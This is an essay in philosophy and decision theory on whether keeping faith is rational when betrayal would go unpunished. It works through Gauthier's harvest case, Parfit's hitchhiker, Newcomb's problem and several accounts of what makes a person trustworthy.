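# Whether It Is Rational to Be Trustworthy When Nothing More Is to Be Gained

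## When does keeping faith bring no further benefit?

Trust usually begins when one person, the trustor, takes a risk by relying on another, the trustee, who only later gets the chance to keep faith or betray. Keeping faith means doing what the trustor relied on the trustee to do, at some sacrifice. The trustee usually benefits from this, because people who return favours get more of them, while people who cheat face legal penalties, gossip and guilt. Philosophers and decision theorists (who study what it is rational to choose, given one's aims and beliefs) have taken a special interest in the exceptions, where the trustee already has the benefit of the trust and will gain nothing more by honouring it. Few doubt that betrayal would be shabby in these cases, but whether it would also be rational is a separate and old question.

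The standard example comes from David Hume's *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Two farmers have corn that ripens a day apart, and both would gain by working the two fields together. But neither has any kindness for the other, so the one with the later harvest expects no return for helping and stays at home. The other does the same, and both lose their crops. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts the story. Your crops ripen first, and your neighbour helps you bring them in. You are selling the farm as soon as the harvest is over and retiring to Florida, where you are unlikely to meet anyone from the district again, so returning the help is now "a pure cost".

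Suppose you gain 100 from your neighbour's help and lose 10 by helping in return, and the same figures hold for your neighbour.

### Taking away the later benefits

A forward-looking payoff is any benefit that the act itself will cause later. Under standard rational choice theory, little else can count as a reason to act. Verbeek (2008) writes in *Reasons and Intentions* that, on this theory, a rational agent "considers only the options ahead". The harvest case is therefore a test only if it excludes the forward-looking payoffs, and there are quite a few of them.

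Keeping faith most obviously brings further benefit when the same people will deal with each other again. If you were staying on the farm, giving up 10 to help with your neighbour's field this year would get you help worth 100 next year, and any competent egoist would do it. Hume explained cooperation among selfish people this way: each returns a service because he foresees what he would lose by refusing. If the case includes repeat dealings, the question is only whether you can calculate your own interest.

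Reputation also gives you a reason to keep faith, because other people may stop trusting you if you don't. Hume thought that a person who says "I promise" accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to perform. Moving to Florida lets you escape that penalty too, so long as your reputation in the district doesn't follow you.

Verbeek has a neater example of a case without legal sanctions. You want a painting that its owner will sell for $100, but you can't get the cash until tomorrow, when the owner leaves for somewhere remote. You promise to transfer the money. Once you have the painting, the seller has no practical way to sue. If a court could enforce the promise, paying would simply be cheaper than breaking it.

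Affection and guilt are harder to exclude, because moving to Florida does not get rid of them. If you are fond of your neighbour, their full barn is part of what you want, and giving up 10 for it may be no loss. Gauthier excludes affection by stipulating indifference. If betrayal would give you a week of bad nights, a day's work may be worth doing to prevent them, and you would be keeping faith for roughly the same reason you would avoid any other discomfort. One commenter on the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's post *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* complains that real people care about integrity, morality and each other, so arguments from simple money payoffs may prove less than they seem to.

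That is a fair complaint about how often the pure case comes up, but the case can still arise. The 10 can stand for what you lose by returning the help after counting conscience, affection and anything else you care about. For someone with a tender conscience, the field has to be bigger before returning the help is a net loss. You don't have to be selfish either. Gauthier allows that your aim might be for the whole world to go well as you see it, provided that your aim and your neighbour's can conflict.

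You gained the 100 because your neighbour helped you, expecting you to return the help. Verbeek, using a term of the philosopher Gregory Kavka, calls such benefits autonomous effects, which come from your commitment to an act rather than from the act itself. You already have these benefits by the time you have to act, so returning the help does not earn you the 100.

### Reasoning backwards

The harvest case is a game with two moves. Your neighbour decides whether to help you, and if they do, you then decide whether to help them.

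| What happens | You | Your neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Your neighbour does not help | 0 | 0 |
| Your neighbour helps, you return it | 90 | 90 |
| Your neighbour helps, you leave | 100 | −10 |

Game theorists solve such games by starting from the last move. At your move you choose between 90 and 100, so you leave. Your neighbour knows your figures and knows that you choose by them, so at the first move they are choosing between −10 and 0, and they stay at home. You both end up with 0, when you could each have had 90.

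Lying won't help you, since Gauthier supposes that you are a poor deceiver and your neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. But you can't sincerely assure someone that you will do something if you believe that you will have sufficient reason not to do it and, being rational, therefore won't. Gauthier concluded that this view of reasons must be wrong and that people should weigh whole courses of action.

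If the backward reasoning is right and both farmers follow it, your neighbour never helps you, so you, the trustee, never have to decide whether to return the help. Yet people do face that decision. Here, your neighbour has helped bring in your corn because he expected, rightly or wrongly, that you would do the same for him.

### The hitchhiker and the boxes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave the same problem higher stakes. Your car breaks down at midnight in a desert. You stop the only other driver and promise a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. You are transparent, meaning that you always give yourself away by a blush or your tone of voice. You are also "never self-denying", meaning that you never do what you believe will be worse for you. Paying would be worse for you once you were home, so you know that you would not pay. The driver can tell, and refuses to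 take you, so you spend the night in the desert.

Parfit thinks you can't just decide, there at the roadside, to keep the promise, because you can't decide to do what you know you will not do. If you can decide to pay, you were wrong to think that you are never self-denying.

Later writers turned this into a stock problem, Parfit's hitchhiker. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an online reference entry, describes you about to die of thirst in the desert when a driver offers you a ride to town for $1,000, which you would withdraw from a cash machine there. The driver is an expert at reading faces and wouldn't bother taking you to small claims court. As in the harvest case, you receive the benefit before you have to do your part, and whether you receive it depends on someone's forecast of whether you will. The hitchhiker case differs mainly in that the forecaster is very good and the benefit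 is far larger than the price.

Decision theorists had already been arguing about forecasts for years because of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. You are shown two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

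Newcomb's problem resembles trust in that filling the box corresponds to helping with your harvest, and leaving the thousand corresponds to helping in return. In *Deserving Trust, II*, the researcher Andrew Critch describes noticing this likeness in his own life: people who know you well can imagine how you would behave in a situation before you are in it, and they decide how far to trust you on that basis. But Newcomb's predictor loses nothing if you take both boxes, and you promised it nothing, whereas your neighbour loses 10 and has a grievance.

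Two theories of rational choice lead to different answers to the puzzle. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about how things stand. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects you expect to be best. In both theories, you multiply the value of each outcome by a probability and add up the results, but the theories differ over which probability to use.

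An evidential decision theorist uses the probability of each state of the world *given the act*. Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, works through the sums for someone 95% confident in the predictor:

- One box: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- Both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

A causal decision theorist objects that the million is already in the box or it isn't, and nothing you do now will move it. So the probability that it is there, call it *p*, has to be the same in both lines:

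- One box: 1,000,000 × *p*
- Both boxes: 1,000,000 × *p* + 1,000

Two-boxing yields 1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever *p* is. Schwarz supports two-boxing by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants you to get as much money as possible. The friend will advise you to take both boxes whether the opaque one is full or empty, so you know the advice without hearing it.

One-boxers reply that they end up richer. The philosopher David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, quotes their taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Two-boxers answer that the one-boxers were lucky in what the boxes held. Schwarz compares them to business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers, though nobody gets rich by flying business class. Philosophers remain divided. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers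 in which 39.0% took both boxes and 31.2% took one.

It might look as if EDT is the theory for people who want to keep faith. A small change to the puzzle spoils that. Make both boxes transparent, and let the predictor fill the big one only on forecasting that you would leave the thousand even with the million in plain view. You look, and the million is there. Taking one box can no longer be *news* that the box is full, because you can see that it is. The probability of a full box is 1 whichever act you suppose, and the sums are 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for both. Evidential and causal decision theorists now agree on taking both. According to Arbital, the hitchhiker has essentially this structure if you value your life at $1,000,000. Followers of either theory would refuse to pay once in town, and so would never get there. (Functional decision theory, a more recent rival, has the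 hitchhiker pay.)

The harvest example can resemble Newcomb's problem with either opaque or transparent boxes. Suppose you had to work your neighbour's field *before* finding out whether they had worked yours, and neighbours predicted such things with 95% accuracy. On EDT, working is worth 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85 and not working is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5, so you should work. Trust normally resembles the transparent version, because the trustee already knows that they have the trustor's help. Once you have watched your neighbour bring in your corn, working is worth 90 and not working is worth 100 on both theories.

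### Acts, policies and when to judge them

Once your field is cleared, leaving gets you 100 and returning the help gets you 90. But while your neighbour was still judging whether to help you, a plan to return any help you got was worth 90, and a plan to leave was worth 0. Both calculations are correct. The first evaluates an act by what will follow from it. The second evaluates a policy, which is a full plan for what you would do in each situation you might meet, and counts everything that results from having that plan, including your neighbour's help.

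The two sums are also made from different points in time. An ex ante judgment is made before it is settled whether anyone will trust you, and an ex post judgment is made once someone has. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) describe the ex ante optimal policy as the one the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, perhaps hypothetical, point before facing the problem. In the original Newcomb's problem, that policy is one-boxing even when the predictor is only 75% accurate, because one-boxing has an expected payoff of $750,000, against $251,000 for two-boxing.

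They add the caveat that, on a causal view, it matters which earlier point you pick. If the predictor worked from your DNA at birth, no commitment you made afterwards could have influenced the forecast, so a causal decision theorist looking ahead from any later date would still plan to take both boxes. In the harvest case, the relevant point is just before your neighbour decides, when a commitment from you could still affect what they do.

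Policies can be compared ex post as well as ex ante, though people tend to treat "policy" and "ex ante" as the same idea. Given that your neighbour has already helped, the policy of returning help is worth 90 to you and the policy of leaving is worth 100. Comparing whole plans therefore doesn't favour keeping faith if you rate the plans by what you know now.

There is little to argue about ex ante. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) observe in *Functional Decision Theory* that a causal decision theorist would gladly accept a binding commitment to one-box if it were offered before the prediction. In the harvest case, you should be willing to pay up to 90 for a device that would force you to return the help, provided your neighbour could see it working. Schwarz accepts this but points out that someone bound in this way makes no decision when the time comes and carries out the plan like an automaton.

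A softer way to prepare is to work on your character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the view that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though the resulting one-boxing is irrational. Parfit examined a self-interest theory with the same structure. On that theory, you have most reason to make yourself trustworthy, if you can, but it is still irrational to pay the driver once you are home.

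So the dispute is about a case where you have no device and are free to return the help or not. Your neighbour helped you because they forecast that you would return it. You keep the 100 whatever you do next. Returning the help will leave you 10 worse off, after counting every later benefit and everything you care about. Leaving aside what you morally owe your neighbour, is it rational to return the help, judged by your own aims?

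## What makes conduct deserving of trust, and not merely reliable?

You might help clear your neighbour's field because you worry that a dispute with them would put off the buyer of your farm, or because you have helped every autumn for thirty years and no longer think about it. Your neighbour gets the corn in either way. Many philosophers would still deny that you had shown yourself worthy of trust, because your neighbour's reliance on you was not part of your reason for helping.

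In the harvest case, you have nothing to gain later, so you lose many of the motives that make people reliable. Whether you would still be trustworthy depends on what trustworthiness is.

### Disappointment and betrayal

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. In one of its examples, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used him as a clock because his habits were so regular. If Kant had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. For Baier, trusting someone means depending on their good will towards you, and depending on their habits or fear isn't enough. If you keep buying food from the local shop after a poisoning scare because you expect the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, you are relying on the shop. You trust the shopkeeper if you also think he wants his customers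 to come to no harm.

If trust can end in betrayal, the trustee's reasons seem to matter as well as what the trustee does. Faulkner (2014), in *The Practical Rationality of Trust*, imagines waiting for someone who has agreed to meet you for a drink near their work. They turn up just as you are about to leave, but only because they were walking home that way. You relied on them to come and they did, but you still resent it. In Hinchman's (2017) *On the Risks of Resting Assured*, a hiker asks his companion to carry a leaf he likes. If she misjudges how fragile it is and packs it too tightly, she has been somewhat incompetent but hasn't betrayed him. If she packs it safely while thinking that he is an idiot and this will shut him up, Hinchman is inclined to say that she has betrayed him, even though the leaf is fine.

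These cases appeal to what we would feel, which is only limited evidence. Cogley complains that theorists use feelings of betrayal as the test for trust without having examined betrayal itself. On a less demanding view, a trustworthy person is simply one who is likely enough to do the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports the supporting argument that we often trust people while knowing very little about their psychology, and are content if their psychology is enough to get the job done.

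Jones (2012), in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, replies that the thin view lumps together people who act from fear, habit, vanity and virtue. Calling them all "trustworthy" explains nothing about them except that they tend to do what they are relied on to do, and nobody could work out how to encourage a trait whose sources have so little in common. The thin view also doesn't tell you what reason you would have to return a neighbour's help. It gives only the probability that you will, which is useful to your neighbour in deciding whether to risk a day's work.

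### Hardin and the end of the relationship

The account of trust that fits most easily with standard rational choice theory is "encapsulated interest", from the political theorist Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002). On this account, to trust you over some matter is to believe that you will do better for yourself by looking after my interests in it. Typically this is because you want our relationship to continue, whether for money, for emotional ties or for its effects on your dealings with other people. You only have to serve those of my interests that I am counting on you to serve.

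Much of ordinary life works like this. Your regular mechanic doesn't have to like you to give you an honest quote, as long as he wants you to come back.

On Hardin's definition, you would be trustworthy if you were staying on the farm, because you would have an interest in your neighbour's help next year. Once you are about to leave for Florida, with no affection for your neighbour and no reputation to protect, it is no longer in your interest to serve theirs, so you are not trustworthy. You were already untrustworthy when your neighbour came over to help, before you drove away with their field uncut, and your neighbour was mistaken about you.

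Jones presses this point with Hardin's own example, taken from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer and a merchant, Trifonov, use army funds to make money for themselves. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov refuses to return what he borrowed and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Jones thinks that Trifonov never treated the officer's dependence on him as a reason to act, and that he met the officer's expectations while the arrangement lasted because doing so was profitable.

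Hardin could accept this and say that the officer should have seen it coming. But the problem also affects earlier deals. Faulkner (2017), in *The Problem of Trust*, notes that if both sides know when their final dealing will be, the case for cooperating fails by backward induction, the same reasoning from the last move that kept both farmers at home. If everyone knows that you will sell up in five years, you have no interest in returning help in the fifth year. Your neighbour therefore won't help you that year, whatever you do in the fourth, so you have nothing to protect in the fourth year either, and so on back to now.

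The encapsulated interest account also has difficulty with some ongoing relationships. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well enough to keep them, because he likes to daydream about having sex with them. He serves enough of their interests to keep the relationship going, but few people would call him trustworthy.

### What calculation leaves out

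Faulkner illustrates the general problem with the Trust Game, an experiment in which an investor has, say, £100 and can send some or all of it to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies whatever the investor sends by, say, four, and the trustee then decides how much to send back. If the investor sends everything and the trustee splits the £400, they get £200 each. If the trustee keeps it all, the investor gets nothing.

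Three conditions together make sending the money look irrational. The investor will lose by relying on a trustee who turns out to be unreliable. The investor knows that they will play only once, or a fixed number of times. And the investor knows nothing about this trustee, except that people in general have a motive to keep the money. Faulkner compares the result to a sceptical puzzle in philosophy, because people in experiments generally cooperate and think that trustees *ought* to send something back.

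Unlike the investor, your neighbour knows you well, which makes things worse if they know that you calculate what you stand to gain. A contract or a second round would give the trustee a reason to cooperate, but only by changing the case into one where the trustee gains by keeping faith.

The philosopher Philip Pettit looked for a motive to be trustworthy that would remain even in a single round. He argues that nearly everyone wants others to think well of them, and a trustor who takes a risk on you shows that they think well of you, so you have their good opinion to lose. Faulkner objects that the trustee may want other things more. That is true in the harvest case, because the 10 you would lose by being trustworthy already accounts for how much you mind your neighbour's contempt.

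The philosopher Martin Hollis drew a broader conclusion in *Trust Within Reason* (1998), arguing that trust needs a notion of reason wider than self-interest. In one sense, he wrote in a passage that Faulkner quotes, we trust people as we trust an apple tree to bear apples and not oranges, or an old alarm clock to ring. Trust in this sense is only prediction. Hollis tested theories of morality, some based on self-interest and some on duty, against Gyges' ring, which in Plato's story makes its wearer invisible and so free to do wrong unpunished. Someone who keeps promises for what they get out of it has no reason to keep them while wearing the ring, and much the same is true once they move away and have nothing more to gain. Hollis found nearly all the theories inadequate, with Rousseau's the possible exception.

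Bernard Williams reached a similar view by thinking about truthfulness. He imagined a hunter who has just made a kill and would rather keep it for his family than tell the others. The group needs its members to share what they know, but each member may do better by listening to the others and keeping quiet. Williams therefore concluded that no society can get by if its members value truthfulness only for its benefits. They have to think that acting as a trustworthy person does is good simply because of the kind of act it is. Faulkner builds his own solution on this idea.

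A community of pure calculators would probably be in serious trouble, but it doesn't follow that you yourself have a reason to clear the field. A free-rider could agree with everything Williams wrote, hope that everyone else comes to value trustworthiness for its own sake, and still leave for Florida without clearing it.

### Motives that outlast the benefit

Good will, as Baier describes it, doesn't depend on future dealings. You can wish your neighbour well enough to spend a day in their field even if you are about to leave for Florida. But Gauthier stipulated that the two farmers in his story have no kindness for each other, so a trustworthy farmer there needs some other motive. Integrity seems to be one, since a stranger may treat you decently out of integrity without caring about you in particular. Jones complains that if "good will" covers integrity, honesty and conscientiousness as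 well as kindness, it means little more than having some positive motive. Shemmer (2025) gives a looser reading of Baier in *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, on which no particular motive is necessary so long as your motives for keeping trust override your motives for breaking it.

Jones's account instead centres on the trustor's dependence. People count on someone when they build into their plans an expectation that will leave them worse off if it is false. You are trustworthy toward a particular person in a particular area of life if you are competent in that area and disposed to treat the fact that they are counting on you as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason can be outweighed, but not easily. You might treat their dependence as compelling because you are a friend or a conscientious doctor, or for no deeper reason at all.

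Behaviour motivated by fear or self-interest doesn't deserve trust, even when it is the right behaviour. Someone who is afraid of you, for example, will keep careful track of what you expect, but if they learn that you can't retaliate on this occasion, they will stop caring whether they let you down.

In the harvest case, your neighbour spent a day in your field assuming you would spend one in theirs. If you leave, they are 10 worse off than if they had stayed at home. Selling the farm doesn't change this, so a farmer who is trustworthy in Jones's sense still has her reason to stay.

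Jones is officially neutral on whether the fact that someone is counting on you is a *good* reason to act. She argues that people who depend on one another have a strong interest in there being agents who treat "he's counting on me" as a reason. That explains why your neighbour would want you to be such a person, but it does not yet show that you have an interest in being one.

An economist might say that if the reason moves you, you must want to do right by people who count on you, and the payoff of 10 should already include that desire. This is roughly the Humean account of motivation, on which people act from a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it. Faulkner thinks this account misdescribes how trustworthy people think. If asked why she went to the trouble, a trustworthy person will say that someone was depending on her and won't mention a desire to stay on good terms.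 He allows that a Humean could appeal to a desire to follow norms of trust.

In the harvest case, if the reason enters as a desire, a strong enough desire cancels the loss of 10 and you have no dilemma. With a weaker one, you are still better off leaving. If the reason can move you without being another desire, you can clear the field at a real loss. You would then be trustworthy, but irrational according to standard rational choice theory.

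In the chapter *Trustworthiness*, Hawley (2019) treats being trustworthy as a matter of avoiding unfulfilled commitments, whatever your motives for meeting them. This takes caution in making new commitments and diligence in meeting those you have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch and lets you eat the leftovers. If he brings less one day, you go hungry, but he hasn't betrayed you. If the two of you had planned to share lunch, he might owe you an apology.

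So whether leaving is untrustworthy depends on what you said to your neighbour. If you told them you would return the help, it is. If they cut your corn unasked while you were out, you may have made no commitment, though they are counting on you just as much. Hawley would accept your clearing the field to avoid a guilty conscience, but the 10 already includes the effect on your conscience, so if you do meet the commitment, it won't be because doing so leaves you better off.

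You could also avoid breaking commitments by never making any. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls this a "clean-hands" vice, referring to people who only ever offer to *try* to meet a deadline. A farmer who admits that he will be gone by the weekend breaks no commitment, but he gets no help and ends up with 0, where a trusted farmer would have had 90.

### Deserving trust when nobody is looking

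According to Critch, you deserve trust if you do today what people who can no longer observe or punish you would have wanted when they decided to trust you. As a test, he asks whether the other person would have trusted him if they had imagined him acting this way beforehand. Your neighbour would not have spent a day working in your corn if they had pictured you driving off afterwards, so you clear the field.

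He traces the idea partly to his father, who kept every promise to him, including ones a child might have forgotten. The idea later grew beyond promises. He once built a small stack of rocks on a beach for someone he loved, never expecting her to see it, and found that he wanted it to stay standing because she would have liked it. He also thinks acting this way is rational because it resembles one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

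Critch insists that being trustworthy is not about having a good reputation. When he tells colleagues that he wants their group to be trustworthy, they often agree that they wouldn't want people to *perceive* them as anything else, and he feels he has failed to make his point. "Optimizing perceptions today just isn't good enough for deserving trust yesterday," he writes. A reputation is what other people believe, and they can be wrong in both directions. A swindler may have an excellent reputation until his fraud is discovered. Jones observes that stereotypes and prejudice can also discourage people from relying on someone who would have come through for them.

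Critch's definition needs a limit because trustors can want a great deal. Your neighbour, for example, might have liked you to work their field, mend the fence and sell them your tractor at half price.

### When the job changes

A trustee can't always just carry out instructions. Baier gives the example of a child sent to post a letter who finds the mailbox sealed. You trust the child to do something sensible, such as bringing the letter home, and not to leave it on the ledge. But a trustee can also take on too much. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she decides it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly she meant it.

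Shemmer asks what a trustworthy person does in unforeseen circumstances. Suppose you agree to mind your friends' baby for two hours, warning them that you have a train to catch soon afterwards. After two hours, they aren't back. Do you miss an important meeting, leave the baby with a neighbour you hardly know, or take her with you to London?

When you can't do exactly what you were trusted to do, doing whatever you like is plainly wrong, but some more respectable rules also fail. One is to complete as much of the task as possible. Suppose your boss sends you out for four pastries for four important guests, and the bakery has only three left. Buying three would mean offending one guest. Another rule is to do what is best for the person who trusts you. If a friend asks for 3% fat yoghurt and the shop has only 5% and fat-free, which she dislikes, you don't honour her trust by choosing the fat-free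 one because it is better for her. A third rule is to do what morality requires. In Shemmer's variation on *The Godfather*, a passing police car prevents a henchman from carrying out a murder for his boss. Morality now requires him to tell the police about the plan, but that would not be keeping faith with his boss. Shemmer asks only what being trustworthy involves, and leaves open whether anyone ought to be.

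He argues that you should act as the trustor would have wanted, had they thought about the new situation. Some trustors need correcting, such as a drunk friend who gave you her car keys at the start of a party and may want them back at the end, when she is even drunker. You should ask how far she would have wanted you to follow her wiser self, and she probably would have wanted you to do so on a matter of life and death. But a man who asks you to post his job application to a philosophy department would not want you to shred it on the grounds that his wiser self would choose another career.

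Being trustworthy can mean refusing what someone asks for. Faulkner describes a thirsty traveller who asks a householder for water from the well in front of the house. The householder says no and goes inside, and the traveller briefly thinks him untrustworthy. But the well is poisoned, and the householder has gone to fetch clean water from a tank at the back.

Shemmer also allows for some refusals. Suppose you agree to drive a package three miles and find on the way that the address is forty miles away. If you would have refused a forty-mile trip at the start, refusing now doesn't count against you. But that earlier refusal would have to make sense given what you care about, and it couldn't rest on a prejudice against the person trusting you.

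In the harvest case, this limit depends on what you would have agreed to *before* your neighbour helped you. Suppose heavy rain has made their field harder to clear, so the work will leave you 30 worse off instead of 10. You would have agreed to that in exchange for their help, because you would still have gained 70 overall. Refusing now would therefore be untrustworthy, even though you already have the 100. If the work would leave you 150 worse off, you would have turned the exchange down, so you can refuse to clear the field without being untrustworthy. You should still do as much of what your neighbour wanted as you would have agreed to, which might mean clearing the half of the field that has drained.

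## If it pays to be a trustworthy person, is it rational to act like one?

A farmer who treats "he's counting on me" as a reason to act, and whose neighbours can see it, gets help with her harvest and ends up with 90. If they can see that she would leave, she gets no help and ends up with 0. So she can have a purely selfish interest in being trustworthy, even though clearing the field will leave her 10 worse off that day. Gauthier argued for about twenty years that this interest also makes it rational to clear the field.

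Gauthier's best-known version of the argument, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), starts from the premise that people are translucent, meaning that others can often tell whether you would keep an agreement once it stopped suiting you, though less reliably than the driver in Parfit's desert. People therefore let the trustworthy into agreements and keep the rest out. Trustworthy people gain more from these agreements than they lose by keeping them, so it is rational to be trustworthy. Gauthier also claimed that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

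He contrasts two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the best expected results for herself. A constrained maximiser is willing to do her part in a joint plan that leaves everyone better off than if they all acted separately. But as Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, she first estimates how likely the others are to do their part, and does hers only if she still expects a better result than if nobody cooperated.

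Suppose that you and your neighbour must each decide whether to work the other's field on the same day, out of each other's sight. You would lose 10 by working and gain 100 if your neighbour worked. A constrained maximiser works if she thinks the chance that her neighbour will work is above one in ten. A straightforward maximiser stays at home even if she is certain that her neighbour will work, because staying at home saves her 10 whatever her neighbour does.

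Constrained maximisers would also avoid the unravelling that is a problem for Hardin's account of trust. Two who recognise each other will exchange help even in a harvest they know to be their last, so neither has a reason to start cheating the year before.

You would gain even more by looking trustworthy while being a straightforward maximiser underneath. In 1986 Gauthier answered that other people can read us too easily for that to work. He later gave up this claim and said that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh what you lose by keeping promises you could have got away with breaking. Parfit, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, asks what those benefits could be for someone who can get away with insincerity. Gauthier's argument does seem to need people who can't hide their dispositions. But even if nobody can hide them, it still has to be shown that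 if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

### The bomb and the coconut

Parfit agrees that you may have good reason to become trustworthy, but he denies that this makes your later acts rational. He uses a different disposition to show why.

You and another man are alone on a desert island, and each of you can see exactly what the other is disposed to do. He has a bomb and has become someone who always carries out his threats. He plans to make you his slave by regularly threatening to set off the bomb. You can stay free only by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since he will then see that threatening you is pointless. You become such a person, but in a momentary lapse he threatens to blow you both to pieces unless you give him a coconut.

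Gauthier originally held that it is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better. He accepted that, on this view, you should keep the coconut and die. He later added the condition that you must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition did make your life go better. That no longer seems true when acting on the disposition would kill you, so you may hand over the coconut.

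Parfit then changes the story so that you know you would have died some time ago if you hadn't learned to ignore threats. A rescue party has also just landed on the beach, and you will soon be free if you give up the coconut. Acquiring the disposition has made your life go better on the whole, so the amended view again implies that it is rational to die rather than give up the coconut. Ignoring threats was useful for years, but why is that a reason to ignore one now, when doing so will get you killed?

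Gauthier could retreat again and count an act as rational only if it comes from a disposition that is making your life go better *at the time*. That deals with the coconut case, but it no longer makes it rational to keep your word in the harvest case. Being trustworthy helped you while your neighbour was deciding whether to help. Once your corn is in and you have no more bargains to make, you would be better off without the disposition, if only for long enough to drive away. Parfit thinks Gauthier has shown, at most, that trustworthiness is in our interests while we are negotiating, and that he needed to show it is still in our interests when we keep our word.

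A trustworthy person may be unable to shed the disposition even if she tries, but Parfit doesn't think this makes acting on it rational. If you couldn't bring yourself to hand over the coconut, we might not blame you, but we would hardly call your death a rational choice.

His other example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing your children unless you unlock your safe. You take a drug that drives you temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats will no longer work on you. Taking the drug is rational, but while it lasts you beat your children because you love them and burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them.

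Gauthier said that these acts were rational too, since they convinced the robber that you were immune to threats. So Parfit supposes that the robber watched you swallow the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then achieves nothing, but it still comes from a disposition that is useful to you at that moment. It would therefore be rational even on Gauthier's most cautious view, and Parfit finds that very hard to believe. The drug also raises a difficulty for Gauthier's defence of trustworthiness, which compared permanent dispositions. If it can be rational to have a temporary disposition, a farmer might do best to stay trustworthy only until his own corn is in.

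Clearing your neighbour's field differs from burning your manuscripts. The robber doesn't care whether you burn them and would leave in any case, but your neighbour came to help because they expected you to clear the field. So someone could reasonably dismiss the burning as a side effect of a useful state and still think that clearing the field has a better claim to be rational. Gauthier's rule about dispositions, however, treats the two acts alike.

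### A theory that recommends another theory

Gauthier also argued for preferring his theory to the standard one. He began by assuming the standard theory, that it is rational to do whatever you can expect to be best for you. He argued that it would be best for you to believe his theory, because you would then become trustworthy and people would deal with you. So the standard theory implies that it is rational to give it up and believe Gauthier's.

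In a letter to Parfit, the philosopher Shelly Kagan raised a dilemma for this argument. If the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, since the two are incompatible. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what we should believe according to it. Either way, the argument doesn't support Gauthier's theory.

Gauthier later stopped using the standard theory as a premise and argued directly that we do better by accepting his own theory. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true. He imagines a demon who rewards people for believing that to act rationally they must be called Bertie and be wearing a pink bow tie. Gauthier had himself imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality, and had accepted that the rewards would not make those beliefs true.

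Parfit makes a similar point about policies. Gauthier had argued that you can't consistently accept a policy and condemn the acts it requires. But Parfit thinks your policy doesn't require the acts. To get your neighbour's help you need only *be* trustworthy, and spending a day working in their field is an unwelcome side effect.

By 1994 Gauthier had an answer to the comparison with false beliefs. Whether a belief is true doesn't depend on how you arrived at it, so we can say that a useful belief is false. He thinks acts have no such independent standard. On his view, an act is rational if good deliberation would lead to it, and a way of deliberating is good if your life goes better when you use it. How well your life goes depends on the acts this way of deliberating makes possible as well as the ones it leads you to choose. A farmer who deliberates in the standard way can never reach the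 point where someone has helped her because she said she would help in return.

He admits that his opponent's view is consistent. He objects only that it implies rational people are sometimes worse off for being rational, and he thinks we should prefer a theory without this implication. Parfit doesn't think the implication counts against the view. If a demon punished people for reasoning well about facts, they would be better off reasoning badly, but nobody would conclude that bad reasoning had become good.

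### Giving your word and meaning it

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier relies less on character and more on the point that you can't sincerely offer help if you expect to have sufficient reason to withhold it. His opponent would like to give the assurance and still be rational in leaving for Florida without helping, and Gauthier tries to rule out each way of doing this.

The opponent might say that the exchange of help gives you *a* reason to clear the field, but that you have a better reason to leave. Then you know you will leave, so your assurance is insincere. The opponent might instead say that the reasons change weight, so that the good of the whole exchange matters most today and saving 10 matters most next week. But you can foresee the change, so you still can't give the assurance sincerely today.

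According to Gauthier, you need a reason to return the help that is strong enough on the day itself. His reason is that returning it is part of the best course of action you can choose. You would do even better by giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it. You can do each, but you can't choose both together, because choosing to leave would make the assurance insincere. He thinks you can't even plan to reconsider when the time comes. Suppose you intend to leave if that looks best on the day. Then you haven't really told your neighbour that you will help.

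This would be a bad theory if it required people to keep every promise. Gauthier imagines promising to meet you tomorrow no matter what, having forgotten that he needs the day to prepare for an important interview. The meeting matters little to you, so surely it is rational for him to skip it.

He had a reason not to limit the theory to assurances that it was rational to give. Suppose you offer $100 for something worth $100 to you, when you should have known that the seller would take $50. Your offer was a mistake, so under the limited theory you could take the object and refuse to pay. A seller who knew you reasoned this way wouldn't deal with you at all.

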